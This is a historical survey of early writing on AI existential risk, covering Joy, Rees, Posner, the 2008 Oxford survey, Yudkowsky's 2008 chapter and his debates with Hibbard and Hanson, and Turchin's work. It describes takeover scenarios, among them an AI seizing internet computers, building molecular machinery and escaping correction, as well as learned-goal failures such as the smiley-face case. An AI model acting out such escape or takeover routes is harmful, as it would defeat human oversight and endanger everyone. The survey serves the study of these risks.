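In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considers robotics together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies also don't require rare materials or large facilities. Individuals or small groups might cause a disaster with knowledge alone, either by accident or on purpose.

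This rule concerns how harm spreads and how many people can start it, so it suits an engineered virus better than a superintelligence. The machine in the Riemann Hypothesis story is dangerous because of what it can work out, and a single copy would be enough to cause the harm. A small group also might not be able to build such a machine if it required expensive hardware.

Joy gives AI far more space than Leslie's abstract does. Early in the essay, he quotes two long passages about intelligent machines. The first, which he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy condemns Kaczynski as criminally insane but sees some merit in his reasoning.

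Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people, and distinguished two cases. In one, the machines make all the decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off would "amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. In the other, humans keep control, but the large systems belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or keep them comfortable and powerless, like domestic animals.

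Joy took the second passage from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until humans could not afford what they needed to live. He added that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

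These passages describe three routes that differ from the one in the 2008 introduction: growing dependence, rule by an elite, and displacement through competition. Dependence and displacement could count as unintended consequences, though making each machine safer might not prevent either. Rule by an elite is a hostile act if the rulers murder people, but it is harder to classify if they mean to be kind. Joy doesn't classify these routes or give a probability for any of them, but he does report two estimates for all dangers together. Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance".

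### Rees and Posner

Rees published a survey of the century's dangers, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. His foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume divides the new threats by who causes them. Some come from humanity's combined actions, such as climate change and the loss of species. Others come from individuals or small groups that technology has made more powerful, such as somebody who builds a virus "on purpose, or even by mistake". Unlike the editors, Rees cares less about intention than about how many people are responsible.

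He leaves AI outside this division and gives it three short sentences in a five-page foreword, in a passage about the later decades of the century. He writes that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need to make, and that we should keep our minds "open, or at least ajar" to such ideas. He does not describe how the machine might cause a catastrophe.

The judge Richard Posner, whose book *Catastrophe* had appeared in 2004, wrote the Oxford volume's chapter on public policy. The editors list five specific cases he discusses, none of which is AI: tsunamis, asteroid impacts, bioterrorism, accelerator experiments and global warming. Posner asks how much governments should spend on prevention, so he compares risks of very different origin by cost and probability. He also explains that governments do too little because politicians serve short terms and small countries hope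 that large ones will pay.

Posner proposes working backwards from the budget when nobody can calculate a risk's probability. If a government spends one million dollars a year to prevent a disaster that would cost a billion, it behaves as if the disaster had an annual chance of about one in 1,000. If that chance seems too low, the government may be spending too little. The same budget for a disaster that would cost 10 trillion dollars implies an annual chance of one in 10 million.

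Bostrom and Cirkovic add that the method fails when a small sum already pays for every useful precaution. AI posed a further problem in 2008 because nobody could say which precautions would work. The method could show that governments were acting as if the risk was tiny, but not whether they were wrong.

### The Oxford survey of July 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The volume launched on the first evening, and Yudkowsky spoke the next day. According to *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), participants received an informal questionnaire that asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered. The respondents were mainly academics who studied various global risks.

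The median answers were as follows.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
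| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, neither of which existed, tied for the highest median estimate of extinction risk. For natural pandemics, the median was 5% for a billion deaths but 0.05% for extinction. For AI it was 5% for both, which fits the editors' view that a superintelligence would leave us either safe or doomed. But the two AI medians may come from different people's answers, so they don't prove that each respondent held this view.

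The overall 19% can't be compared directly with Bostrom's minimum of 25% from 2002, which had no time limit and covered more than extinction. The survey counted only deaths, so it would not have included permanent rule by an AI or its owners if nobody died.

Sandberg and Bostrom ask readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and mention several possible biases. People may give a danger a higher probability when a question divides it into parts, or when examples come easily to mind. Some respondents may be optimists or pessimists. The summary also leaves out blank answers, although a blank might have meant zero. Suppose, for example, that nine people answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 20%, which gives a median of 5%. If four others leave the question blank because they think the event impossible, counting those blanks as zeros reduces the median to 3%.

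The audience may also have affected the results. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes usually already think the subject is worth their time, and these respondents had just had the chance to hear about the AI chapter's author and his concerns. Their answers show what one informed group thought in 2008, years before anyone could study the AI systems that later made the question urgent.

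The survey divided nanotechnology into weapons and accidents, and the median estimate of the risk of extinction was ten times as high for weapons. It had only one question about AI, which covered everything from a machine that escaped control to one that a government used in a war, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which of these the respondents feared. A death in a war fought with superintelligent weapons could also have been counted under both AI and wars.

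Some respondents did worry about who would control the technology. When asked what they would tell policymakers about AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking, some recommended that governments avoid funding these technologies. Others wanted crash programmes to put them in the right hands and help people understand the risks.

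## The failure routes in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

The Oxford survey asked about superintelligent AI as a single danger. Yudkowsky's chapter in the volume, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), describes several ways people might cause an AI catastrophe without wanting one. The August 2006 draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, but they might press it if they thought it did something else.

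Yudkowsky considered AI the hardest risk in the book to discuss. There are no accident statistics for it, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no well-confirmed theory that could rule out a disaster, as there is for physics experiments. He thought this made AI more worrying. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to give the risk a tiny probability, but it can't justify a high one either.

### Imagining AI as human

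People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky argues that this works because the working parts of the brain must be nearly the same in everyone. If a complex organ needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have the whole set. Natural selection therefore can't build complex machinery out of genes that most members of a species lack. An AI has no such shared ancestry, and he suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

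Knowing that a machine is different may not prevent the mistake. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people said they believed God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described someone who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment tested how people remember stories, so it is only indirect evidence about how AI researchers design software.

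The same bias can also appear in an argument. Old science-fiction magazines showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. If someone objects that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might answer that an advanced alien could re-engineer itself to like soft skin. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

The first failure route follows from this bias. Researchers assemble an AI from methods that happen to work, without understanding how the combined system functions. They assume it will be friendly, but can't explain what would make it so. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from their confidence, because ignorance is not deadly if the researchers know they are ignorant.

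### Capability and motive

In a second route, somebody builds a dangerous AI and takes little care because they don't think it could hurt them. Yudkowsky blames this on the usual picture of intelligence, which compares a clever professor with a less clever but richer executive. He prefers to compare humans with other animals. Humans had no impressive claws or armour, and nothing about them suggested they would one day drive tanks. He adds that intelligence produced the guns that some people say it is no match for.

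Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a kind of optimization process, which he defines as a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces" to produce coherent effects in the world. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a car's atoms would make a working car, so whoever designed it must have been a powerful optimizer. Natural selection also hits small targets, though it has no mind.

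Yudkowsky argues that a process can be very good at reaching its target whatever the target is. He calls the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also need a goal that led it to bake them. Pessimists commit the fallacy when they argue that AI will wipe out humanity because it could, as do optimists who argue the same way that it will cure diseases. In his view, the task is to choose a particular design whose good effects people can justify expecting, not to predict what AIs in general will do.

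Yudkowsky's own warning also has to explain why a capable AI would do harm, since otherwise he would be inferring harm from capability himself. He gives that explanation later in the chapter, using the idea of convergent subgoals from the 2001 document. Unless the AI's target specifically takes account of people, it has a reason to kill them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI with a modest target that it could fully achieve might leave most of the solar system alone.

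### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky based his case for a sudden change on self-improvement. Humans learn and invent, but they haven't redesigned the brain that does the learning, whereas an AI could rewrite the parts of itself that do the rewriting. He responded to people who doubted this because AI research was slow by describing a surprise from the history of physics that he called loosely analogous.

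In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reaction would die out unless *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, was at least 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

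The team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942, with cadmium-covered rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next day they drew out the last rod a little at a time. The radiation rose after each step and then levelled off, as Fermi had said it would. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept climbing.

Yudkowsky's first lesson was that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of what researchers are building. Fermi's pile took years to achieve, but once it was running, it changed on the timescale of nuclear reactions. The second lesson was that a small difference near a threshold can have an enormous effect. Fermi's team added material slowly and steadily, yet the pile's behaviour changed abruptly. Yudkowsky similarly contrasted an AI in which each self-improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average with one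 in which it leads to 1.0006.

With the lower figure, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in total, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.9994)), and the process then stops. With the higher figure, the process has no limit but starts slowly. The number of improvements per round takes about 1,156 rounds to double, which would be more than three years if a round lasted a day, or about 19 minutes if it lasted a second. The analogy therefore gives a reason to expect a threshold, but the speed beyond it depends on how long each round takes.

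It also depends on whether the ratio stays above 1. While uranium is plentiful, a neutron late in a chain reaction can split an atom as easily as an early one. But improvements to a program may become harder to find once its designers, or the program itself, have made the easy ones. The ratio would then fall below 1, and progress would level off as the radiation did that morning.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a leap. Evolution enlarged the brains of our ancestors gradually, but their abilities jumped within a few tens of thousands of years. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal area about six times as large. A promising prototype might also attract another $100 million, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but nobody could calculate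 the effect. Finally, progress might only look sudden, because people regard everything below a dull human as stupid and might not notice an AI's progress until it rose from that level to Einstein's in a month.

As in 2001, Yudkowsky wanted designers to plan for a sharp jump in the AI's intelligence, and not to rely on being able to monitor or rewrite the AI against its will. He also thought they had to start early, because the necessary theory would take years to develop and he expected little warning.

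### What a fast mind might do

Yudkowsky argued that a mind could be much faster than a human's because human neurons are slow. Their signals travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He saw no physical obstacle to a brain that ran a million times faster, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

Such a mind would still depend on slow human hands at first, so it would look for a quick way to build faster tools. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, obtains custom molecules by courier and uses them to make simple molecular machinery. This might take a week, or about 19,000 years of the AI's own thinking time. He presented the route as one person's invention and warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even if it sounds more convincing. A flaw in the courier route would therefore not refute the wider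 claim, but that claim has no firm time estimate behind it.

Yudkowsky also considered a milder case, in which there are many AIs and none is much cleverer than a human genius. The contest would resemble a conflict between nations. If the AIs won a war and killed everyone, he would call the result a bang, in Bostrom's terms. If they came to control the economy and pursued goals that seem worthless to us, he would call it "a Shriek, Whimper, or Crunch", without saying which. He thought the whole scenario unlikely, because he saw no reason for AI to pass every lower level of intelligence and then stop at ours.

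### Technical and philosophical failure

The chapter replaces the 2001 document's long list of failures with two broad categories, both for people trying to build a Friendly AI. In a *technical failure*, the AI doesn't work the way its makers think it does, because they have misunderstood their own code. In a *philosophical failure*, its makers try to build the wrong thing, so humanity wouldn't benefit even if they succeeded. Yudkowsky calls the categories informal and fuzzy, and says one project can fail in both ways.

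Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, though he says any favourite political system could take its place. The early communists predicted that people under communism would be happier and work shorter hours, and they judged that such a world would be good. An AI that could learn might discover that the prediction was false. But if its makers had programmed communism as the end, rather than as a means to that better world, the AI would still pursue it.

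Yudkowsky contrasts this with errors of fact that an AI could correct. If Charles Babbage had built an AI before Copernicus, it might have started with the belief that the Sun went round the Earth. Its makers wouldn't have needed to know the right answer if they had taught it to learn from evidence. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be able to revise its makers' political plans in the same way. This solves only part of the problem, since people who agree about a policy's effects can still disagree about whether those effects are good.

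Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army, in which researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the remaining 100 correctly but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

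The researchers in the story tested the network on 100 photographs, and it got them all right. Guessing would almost never produce that result, so they had good evidence that the network had learned something. But the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs. Yudkowsky considers this kind of failure especially dangerous because the system works until its circumstances change.

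Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, because he couldn't find a first-hand report. It is better as an illustration than as evidence, although he says that people who build neural networks have to guard against such failures in practice.

He applied the story to a 2001 article in which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that the machines would want people to be happy.

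Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A young AI trying to produce smiles could do so only by helping people, so it would seem to work perfectly. Once it became a superintelligence with nanotechnology, it could produce far more smiles by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, and its makers could no longer correct it.

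The example also has a philosophical side. Even if the machine counted only real human faces, as its makers intended, it might drug people or alter their brains to keep them smiling. If the makers meant happiness and chose smiles as a sign of it, the code doesn't express what they meant. If a smiling population was itself their goal, they set out to build the wrong thing. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the makers wanted, and they may not have decided.

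Neither category includes someone who uses an obedient AI to conquer a country, because that person isn't trying to build Friendly AI. They also exclude a researcher who builds a powerful AI without considering Friendliness, although the chapter treats that case as a serious danger.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard read the draft in June 2006 and thought it misrepresented him. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to repeat. Hibbard (2006) objects in *Reply to AIRisk* that reinforcement learning is a general framework separating a machine's motives from its means, whereas the army's network was one particular algorithm. He had never proposed using such a network.

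He also found the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth and pointed out that existing programs could already identify particular people in surveillance videos.

Yudkowsky replied by e-mail that the problem applied generally to systems that learn from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoided it. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would also have learned to detect clouds. The result seems stupid only to someone who already knows that the researchers wanted the network to detect tanks. He also rejected the idea that the AI would examine its code and notice a mistake, because "The AI *is* the code."

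In a later message, Yudkowsky distinguished between *discriminating* and *classifying*. Any computer can discriminate between a smiley face and a smiling person because the images contain different data, but nothing in the images determines whether they belong in the same class. In his example, an AI is trained on 15 items: three human smiles marked "plus", and twelve animals, boats and a car marked "minus". It later encounters 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The training items fit a rule that puts only the human smiles in the plus class, but they also fit one that includes the smiley faces. More computing power alone doesn't enable the AI to determine which rule its makers had in mind.

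Hibbard answered that people classify things for one another all the time and mostly agree, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them too if its training rewarded agreement. By then he had given up the idea of fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two layers of learning, in which people's continuing agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its behaviour.

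Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine might now fill space with tiny loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!" and count them as human agreement. Hibbard replied that human consensus on what counts as a human is very clear. But he accepted one correction to his wording, that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do" instead of "recognize as accurately as any human".

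Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the contradiction. A machine could identify human faces perfectly, and even predict exactly what its makers would prefer, yet still have goals that give value to every smile-shaped object. Hibbard is right that this doesn't show that such a failure would be inevitable, or even likely, under his later proposal. While people can still correct the machine, continuing feedback would catch some errors that fixed training would miss. That protection is weakest in the case Yudkowsky feared, where the machine becomes too powerful to correct before it encounters the examples that would reveal its errors.

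In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in his 2001 document that he still considered correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

Yudkowsky sorts remedies by how many people have to cooperate. A *local* strategy needs one group with enough talent and money for a particular task. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group, such as voters or countries, to act in a certain way. A *unanimous* strategy fails if one person or small group refuses. He thought raising 100 million dollars was much easier than bringing about a global political change, and considered unanimous strategies impossible.

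Which strategy could work depends on the balance of power between AIs. Yudkowsky argued that this balance depends on what is technically possible and that nobody can change it by choice.

| What proves to be true of AI | What safety requires |
|---|---|
| A few hostile AIs can do damage, but not on a global scale | Most developers build Friendly AIs |
| People can recognise Friendly AIs and give them power that they can later withdraw | Somebody works out how to build a Friendly AI |
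| The first AI past some threshold determines the outcome | The first such AI is Friendly |
| Any hostile AI could destroy humanity, and nothing can stop people from building more | Nobody ever builds a hostile AI |

In the first case, ordinary laws would help. Governments could require researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness, or punish those whose AIs caused harm. In the last case, he thought humanity was doomed, and compared the situation to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being the fatal one, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

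He considered the third case the most likely and called it a *first-mover effect*. His precedent was our own species, which is evolutionarily very close to chimpanzees but crossed the decisive thresholds a little earlier and now controls the planet. If AI works the same way, a single project could in principle make the world safe, but it would have to solve an extremely difficult problem on its first attempt.

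Yudkowsky planned to prepare for a sharp jump in intelligence and switch to a majoritarian strategy if none occurred. He thought the technical work would be useful either way. That is plausible for published research on Friendliness, but less so for an attempt to build the first superintelligence. Such an attempt might encourage rivals to hurry, and the project's staff would be deciding for everyone else.

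The dispute about small projects has continued. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, one contributor allows that a large international project would follow a more ethical procedure than a small team such as Yudkowsky's institute in 2010, but expects the outcome to be no better, and probably much worse. The project would still have to invent its own theory of ethics, and its leading staff could still end up in a position to seize power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first.

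Yudkowsky worried that faster hardware lets people build an AI with less understanding while doing nothing to make the AI Friendly. He joked, in a variation on Moore's Law (the rule that computing power grows at a steady exponential rate), that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Still, he did not campaign for limits on computing power. He expected researchers to fight restrictions on supercomputers, and thought the restrictions would do little good because laptops eventually match older supercomputers.

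### AI as a remedy for other risks

The chapter's title calls AI both a positive and a negative factor because a Friendly superintelligence might deal with most of the other dangers in the book. Yudkowsky warned that people who underestimated AI could overlook both a threat and their best hope of survival.

Like Bostrom in 2002, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he specified that it had to be Friendly. He also described how nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous. Even if a well-meaning international body kept nanotechnology safe, it would probably let people have the tiny, extremely powerful computers that the technology made possible. Somebody could then use one to produce an unFriendly AI by brute force.

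This strengthens the case for developing AI before nanotechnology. In the invented example for Bostrom's argument, humanity had a 56% chance of surviving both technologies if nanotechnology came first. If the new computers raised the risk from AI from 30% to 40%, that chance would fall to 48%. As with Bostrom's argument, the advantage of developing AI first could disappear if haste made AI riskier.

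Yudkowsky was more sceptical than Bostrom or Hanson about uploads as a route to superintelligence. He argued that by the time engineers could scan a brain in enough detail, they would have far more computing power than they needed for an AI, and probably enough understanding of the mind to build one. Improving an upload would also mean altering a brain that had not evolved to be altered, and the result might be insane. He compared this to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aircraft. If he was right, a takeover by an upload, which heads Bostrom's list of shrieks, was unlikely to come before AI.

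Yudkowsky didn't claim much confidence that AI was the safer course, and said he might change jobs if somebody found an easier way to enhance people. An enhanced human would at least start with human values. He objected to waiting for enhancement, because if AI turned out to be easier, the first AI might arrive before the enhanced people who were supposed to make it safe.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

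A first mover matters only if it can gain a large lead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps its best improvements to itself until it can produce almost anything more cheaply than its competitors, and then takes over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

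Yudkowsky's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. But the team never became radically more productive than everyone else, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

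Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas would have saved Engelbart's team. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would escape this need when Engelbart's team had not.

He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor can get ahead. The lead is likely to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each success makes the next one easier. It will be smaller if competitors buy from one another, share standards or can copy one another's work. He believed that information had leaked more and more easily over history. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but farming and industry spread to many groups, and he expected the next great change to be more like farming and industry.

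Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions mattered and added one he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his staff, but the staff still had ordinary brains. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects with different values would share their discoveries as freely as Engelbart shared the mouse. An AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs from using them.

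Hanson answered that he didn't see why an AI's successes should build on one another more than a human team's would with good tools. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of Yudkowsky's positions from the end of the debate, contains a partial reply to the point about thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to learn more than a human from less data, so a small group of programmers could teach it at first, and it could later learn from a huge pool of electronic data. He listed his positions without justifying them, so the claim gives anyone who accepts Hanson's view of innovation little reason to reconsider.

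Engelbart is a weak precedent for a machine that redesigns itself, because his tools never changed the minds that used them. Hanson's point about copying still holds, since rivals can learn a self-improving AI's methods. In September 2008, a reviewer of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book called some of the chapter's claims about speed implausible, but argued that Yudkowsky needed only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on how fast AI improves.

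The dependence looks stronger if copying takes a fixed time. Suppose rivals are always six months behind the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as they are. If it doubles every week, six months amount to 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable. If rivals can copy each advance within a week, the leader is at most twice as capable, even at that speed.

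## AI in Turchin's 2008 Russian monograph and risk roadmaps

In 2008, the same year as the Oxford volume, Turchin published a book-length survey of catastrophes in Russian, *Структура глобальной катастрофы* (*Structure of the Global Catastrophe*), subtitled "Risks of human extinction in the XXI century". His attempts to translate it into English went badly, and he later turned its material into articles. The monograph's text was not accessible, so this section relies on catalogue entries, a translation by Turchin and his later writing, and can't show how the book treated AI.

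### Publication

The Future of Humanity Institute's list of publications names Lulu.com, a self-publishing company, as the publisher of Turchin's book. The institute's entry for Bostrom's contribution, *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (Bostrom 2008), describes an online book instead. It was the second volume of the series "Dialogues about the Future", edited by I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd. The Moscow publisher URSS published an edition in 2010, which scholars were still citing in 2023.

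The odd title of Bostrom's piece is probably a mistranslation. The Russian phrase *вводное слово* can mean introductory remarks, but in grammar it means a parenthetical word such as "however". Bostrom therefore probably wrote a preface. Its length is unclear because the "pp. 22" at the end of the entry could mean 22 pages or page 22.

Turchin published a second book in the same year, *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* (Турчин 2008), or *War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World*. A Russian library catalogue lists it as a 320-page paperback. Its title suggests that it treats disasters separately, whereas the monograph's suggests an account of how they relate to each other.

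### How disasters combine

Turchin has since said that he tried to explore in the monograph how one catastrophe can lead to another or coincide with it, an idea he considers crucial. He has also described how a collapse that left survivors might still end in extinction.

In his example, survivors live by scavenging from the ruins instead of farming or making things. This economy keeps shrinking, people learn few useful skills, and local warlords benefit and fight over what is left. Turchin compares it to the former Soviet Union, where selling a factory for scrap was sometimes more profitable than running it. The survivors would also find weapons far more easily than working factories, and the germs or radioactive material that caused the collapse might still be there. More people could then die than grow up, until nobody was left.

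Hanson makes much the same point with his comparison to a fall downstairs. Turchin adds that what the old society left behind could make recovery harder, so the fall might continue for decades.

A list of single disasters can miss this danger even if every probability on it is correct. In an invented example, a severe pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and humanity could survive either but not both. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a pandemic raises the chance of war to 30%, the chance of both is 3%, even if the overall chance of war is still 10%. Anyone estimating the risk of extinction therefore has to know how the dangers affect one another.

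### Bostrom's categories in Russian

Turchin also helped bring Bostrom's taxonomy to Russian readers. A Russian website lists Alexey Valerievich Turchin as the translator of an undated Russian version of the 2002 article, *УГРОЗЫ CУЩЕСТВОВАНИЮ ЧЕЛОВЕЧЕСТВА. АНАЛИЗ СЦЕНАРИЕВ ВЫМИРАНИЯ* (*Threats to the Existence of Humanity: An Analysis of Extinction Scenarios*). The translation appears under the heading "Philosophy and synergetics" (synergetics is the study of self-organising systems).

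Some of Bostrom's category names change meaning slightly in Russian. The article's notes translate "crunch" as *сужение* (narrowing) and "shriek" as *скрип*, which is closer to "creak". "Narrowing" is confusing because Bostrom defines the shriek, not the crunch, by how narrow the posthuman world is. A Russian reader who went by the names alone might therefore classify a world run for one selfish upload as a crunch instead of a shriek.

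The translation also helps to explain the monograph's title. Bostrom writes in a note that the deaths of 150,000 people a day might be part of an ongoing existential disaster, which Turchin translates as a potentially *global* catastrophe. Elsewhere in the notes, he translates "existential risks" more literally, as "risks to existence". So the title *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* probably doesn't refer to the wider class in the Oxford volume. The subtitle, about human extinction, supports this reading.

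### The prevention roadmap of 2014

Turchin later drew large diagrams that he called maps or roadmaps. They grew out of the same interests but are not part of the pre-2010 literature. In his roadmap for preventing catastrophe (Turchin, 2014), dated 2014–2017, he ranks plans A1 to A3 as the best, while plans B, C and D offer only a small chance of survival. Plans A1 to A3 could proceed together until their later stages.

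The roadmap includes AI as a remedy. Turchin quotes Bostrom's definition of a singleton and adds a "Super AI" that would prevent every possible risk and give humanity immortality and happiness. This describes the best possible outcome of a singleton more than a way of reaching it.

Another group of proposals, "controlled regression", goes in the opposite direction. It includes using a small catastrophe to prevent a large one, which Turchin credits to Willard Wells, and giving up dangerous science, which he credits to Kaczynski. It also includes an ecological civilisation without technology, limits on personal and collective intelligence, and a world divided among several powers, which Turchin notes might make wars more likely.

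Several of these remedies would be crunches by Bostrom's definition if they were permanent. Someone who cares only about extinction could still prefer them to a high risk of death, and a temporary retreat might leave humanity's potential intact.

### The map of extinction risks

Turchin traces his interest in complete lists partly to a conversation while he was working on the monograph. He recalls in *A Map: Typology of Human Extinction Risks* that in 2008 he took the book to a family friend, the geologist Aranovich, for review. They discussed a proposal to send instruments to the Earth's core inside at least 60,000 tons of molten iron, which would melt its way down. Cirkovic had argued that such a probe might leave a channel through which gas and molten rock could escape, change the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth.

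Aranovich replied that his institute had designed a simpler and cheaper probe, a nuclear reactor that would melt through rock at 1,000 kilometres a month. At that speed it would reach the core, about 2,900 kilometres down, in about three months. Nobody had the money to build the probe, and Turchin advised against building it.

He was most surprised by how easily he had learned of it. If a friend from outside the field knew of a possible way to destroy humanity without fully recognising it, specialists in other subjects might know of many more. This is one anecdote about an unbuilt machine whose danger nobody has demonstrated, so we can't infer from it how many such dangers exist. But it is a practical reason to include "something unforeseen" entries, as Bostrom's lists do, and to ask people outside the field what those entries might contain.

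Turchin eventually collected about 100 risks, not all of which he considered really dangerous. He arranged them by mechanism and by the historical period in which each could happen, and compared the arrangement to a periodic table. He also graded them as main, possible or hypothetical. He based the periods on Kurzweil's model of exponential technological growth, in which extremely powerful technologies arrive in the mid-twenty-first century.

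Sorting risks by mechanism gives AI its own category, which Bostrom's four-part scheme does not, and sorting them by period shows how the danger could change as the technology develops. But the periods depend on Kurzweil's model. If powerful AI arrived much earlier or later than he expected, its entry would be in the column for the wrong period, though the mechanism might be the same.

Turchin hoped the table would help him predict new risks. Gaps in the periodic table pointed to undiscovered elements because the properties of elements recur in a regular pattern. No similar pattern connects mechanisms of extinction with historical periods, so an empty cell might indicate an overlooked danger or an impossible combination. Turchin's table is still a useful prompt, since someone who has listed the dangers of AI in 2050 can ask what a weaker system might do in 2030.

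One reader asked how Turchin had chosen the probabilities in the columns for 2030 and 2050. Turchin answered that they were "more or less arbitrary" and were meant to show that the risks were high and growing. He wanted a total of around 50%, in line with other writers' estimates, and cited Leslie's 30% over 200 years and Rees's 50% over 100 years.

These two estimates differ more than they appear to, because at a constant annual risk Leslie's figure implies about 16% per century, less than a third of Rees's. If Turchin meant his total to apply by 2050, it would be well above even Rees's estimate, since a constant risk of 50% per century gives only about 22% over 35 years. A risk that peaks early could explain the difference, and Turchin did expect the dangers to grow, but his 50% figure would then depend on his model of the future and not on the estimates he cited.

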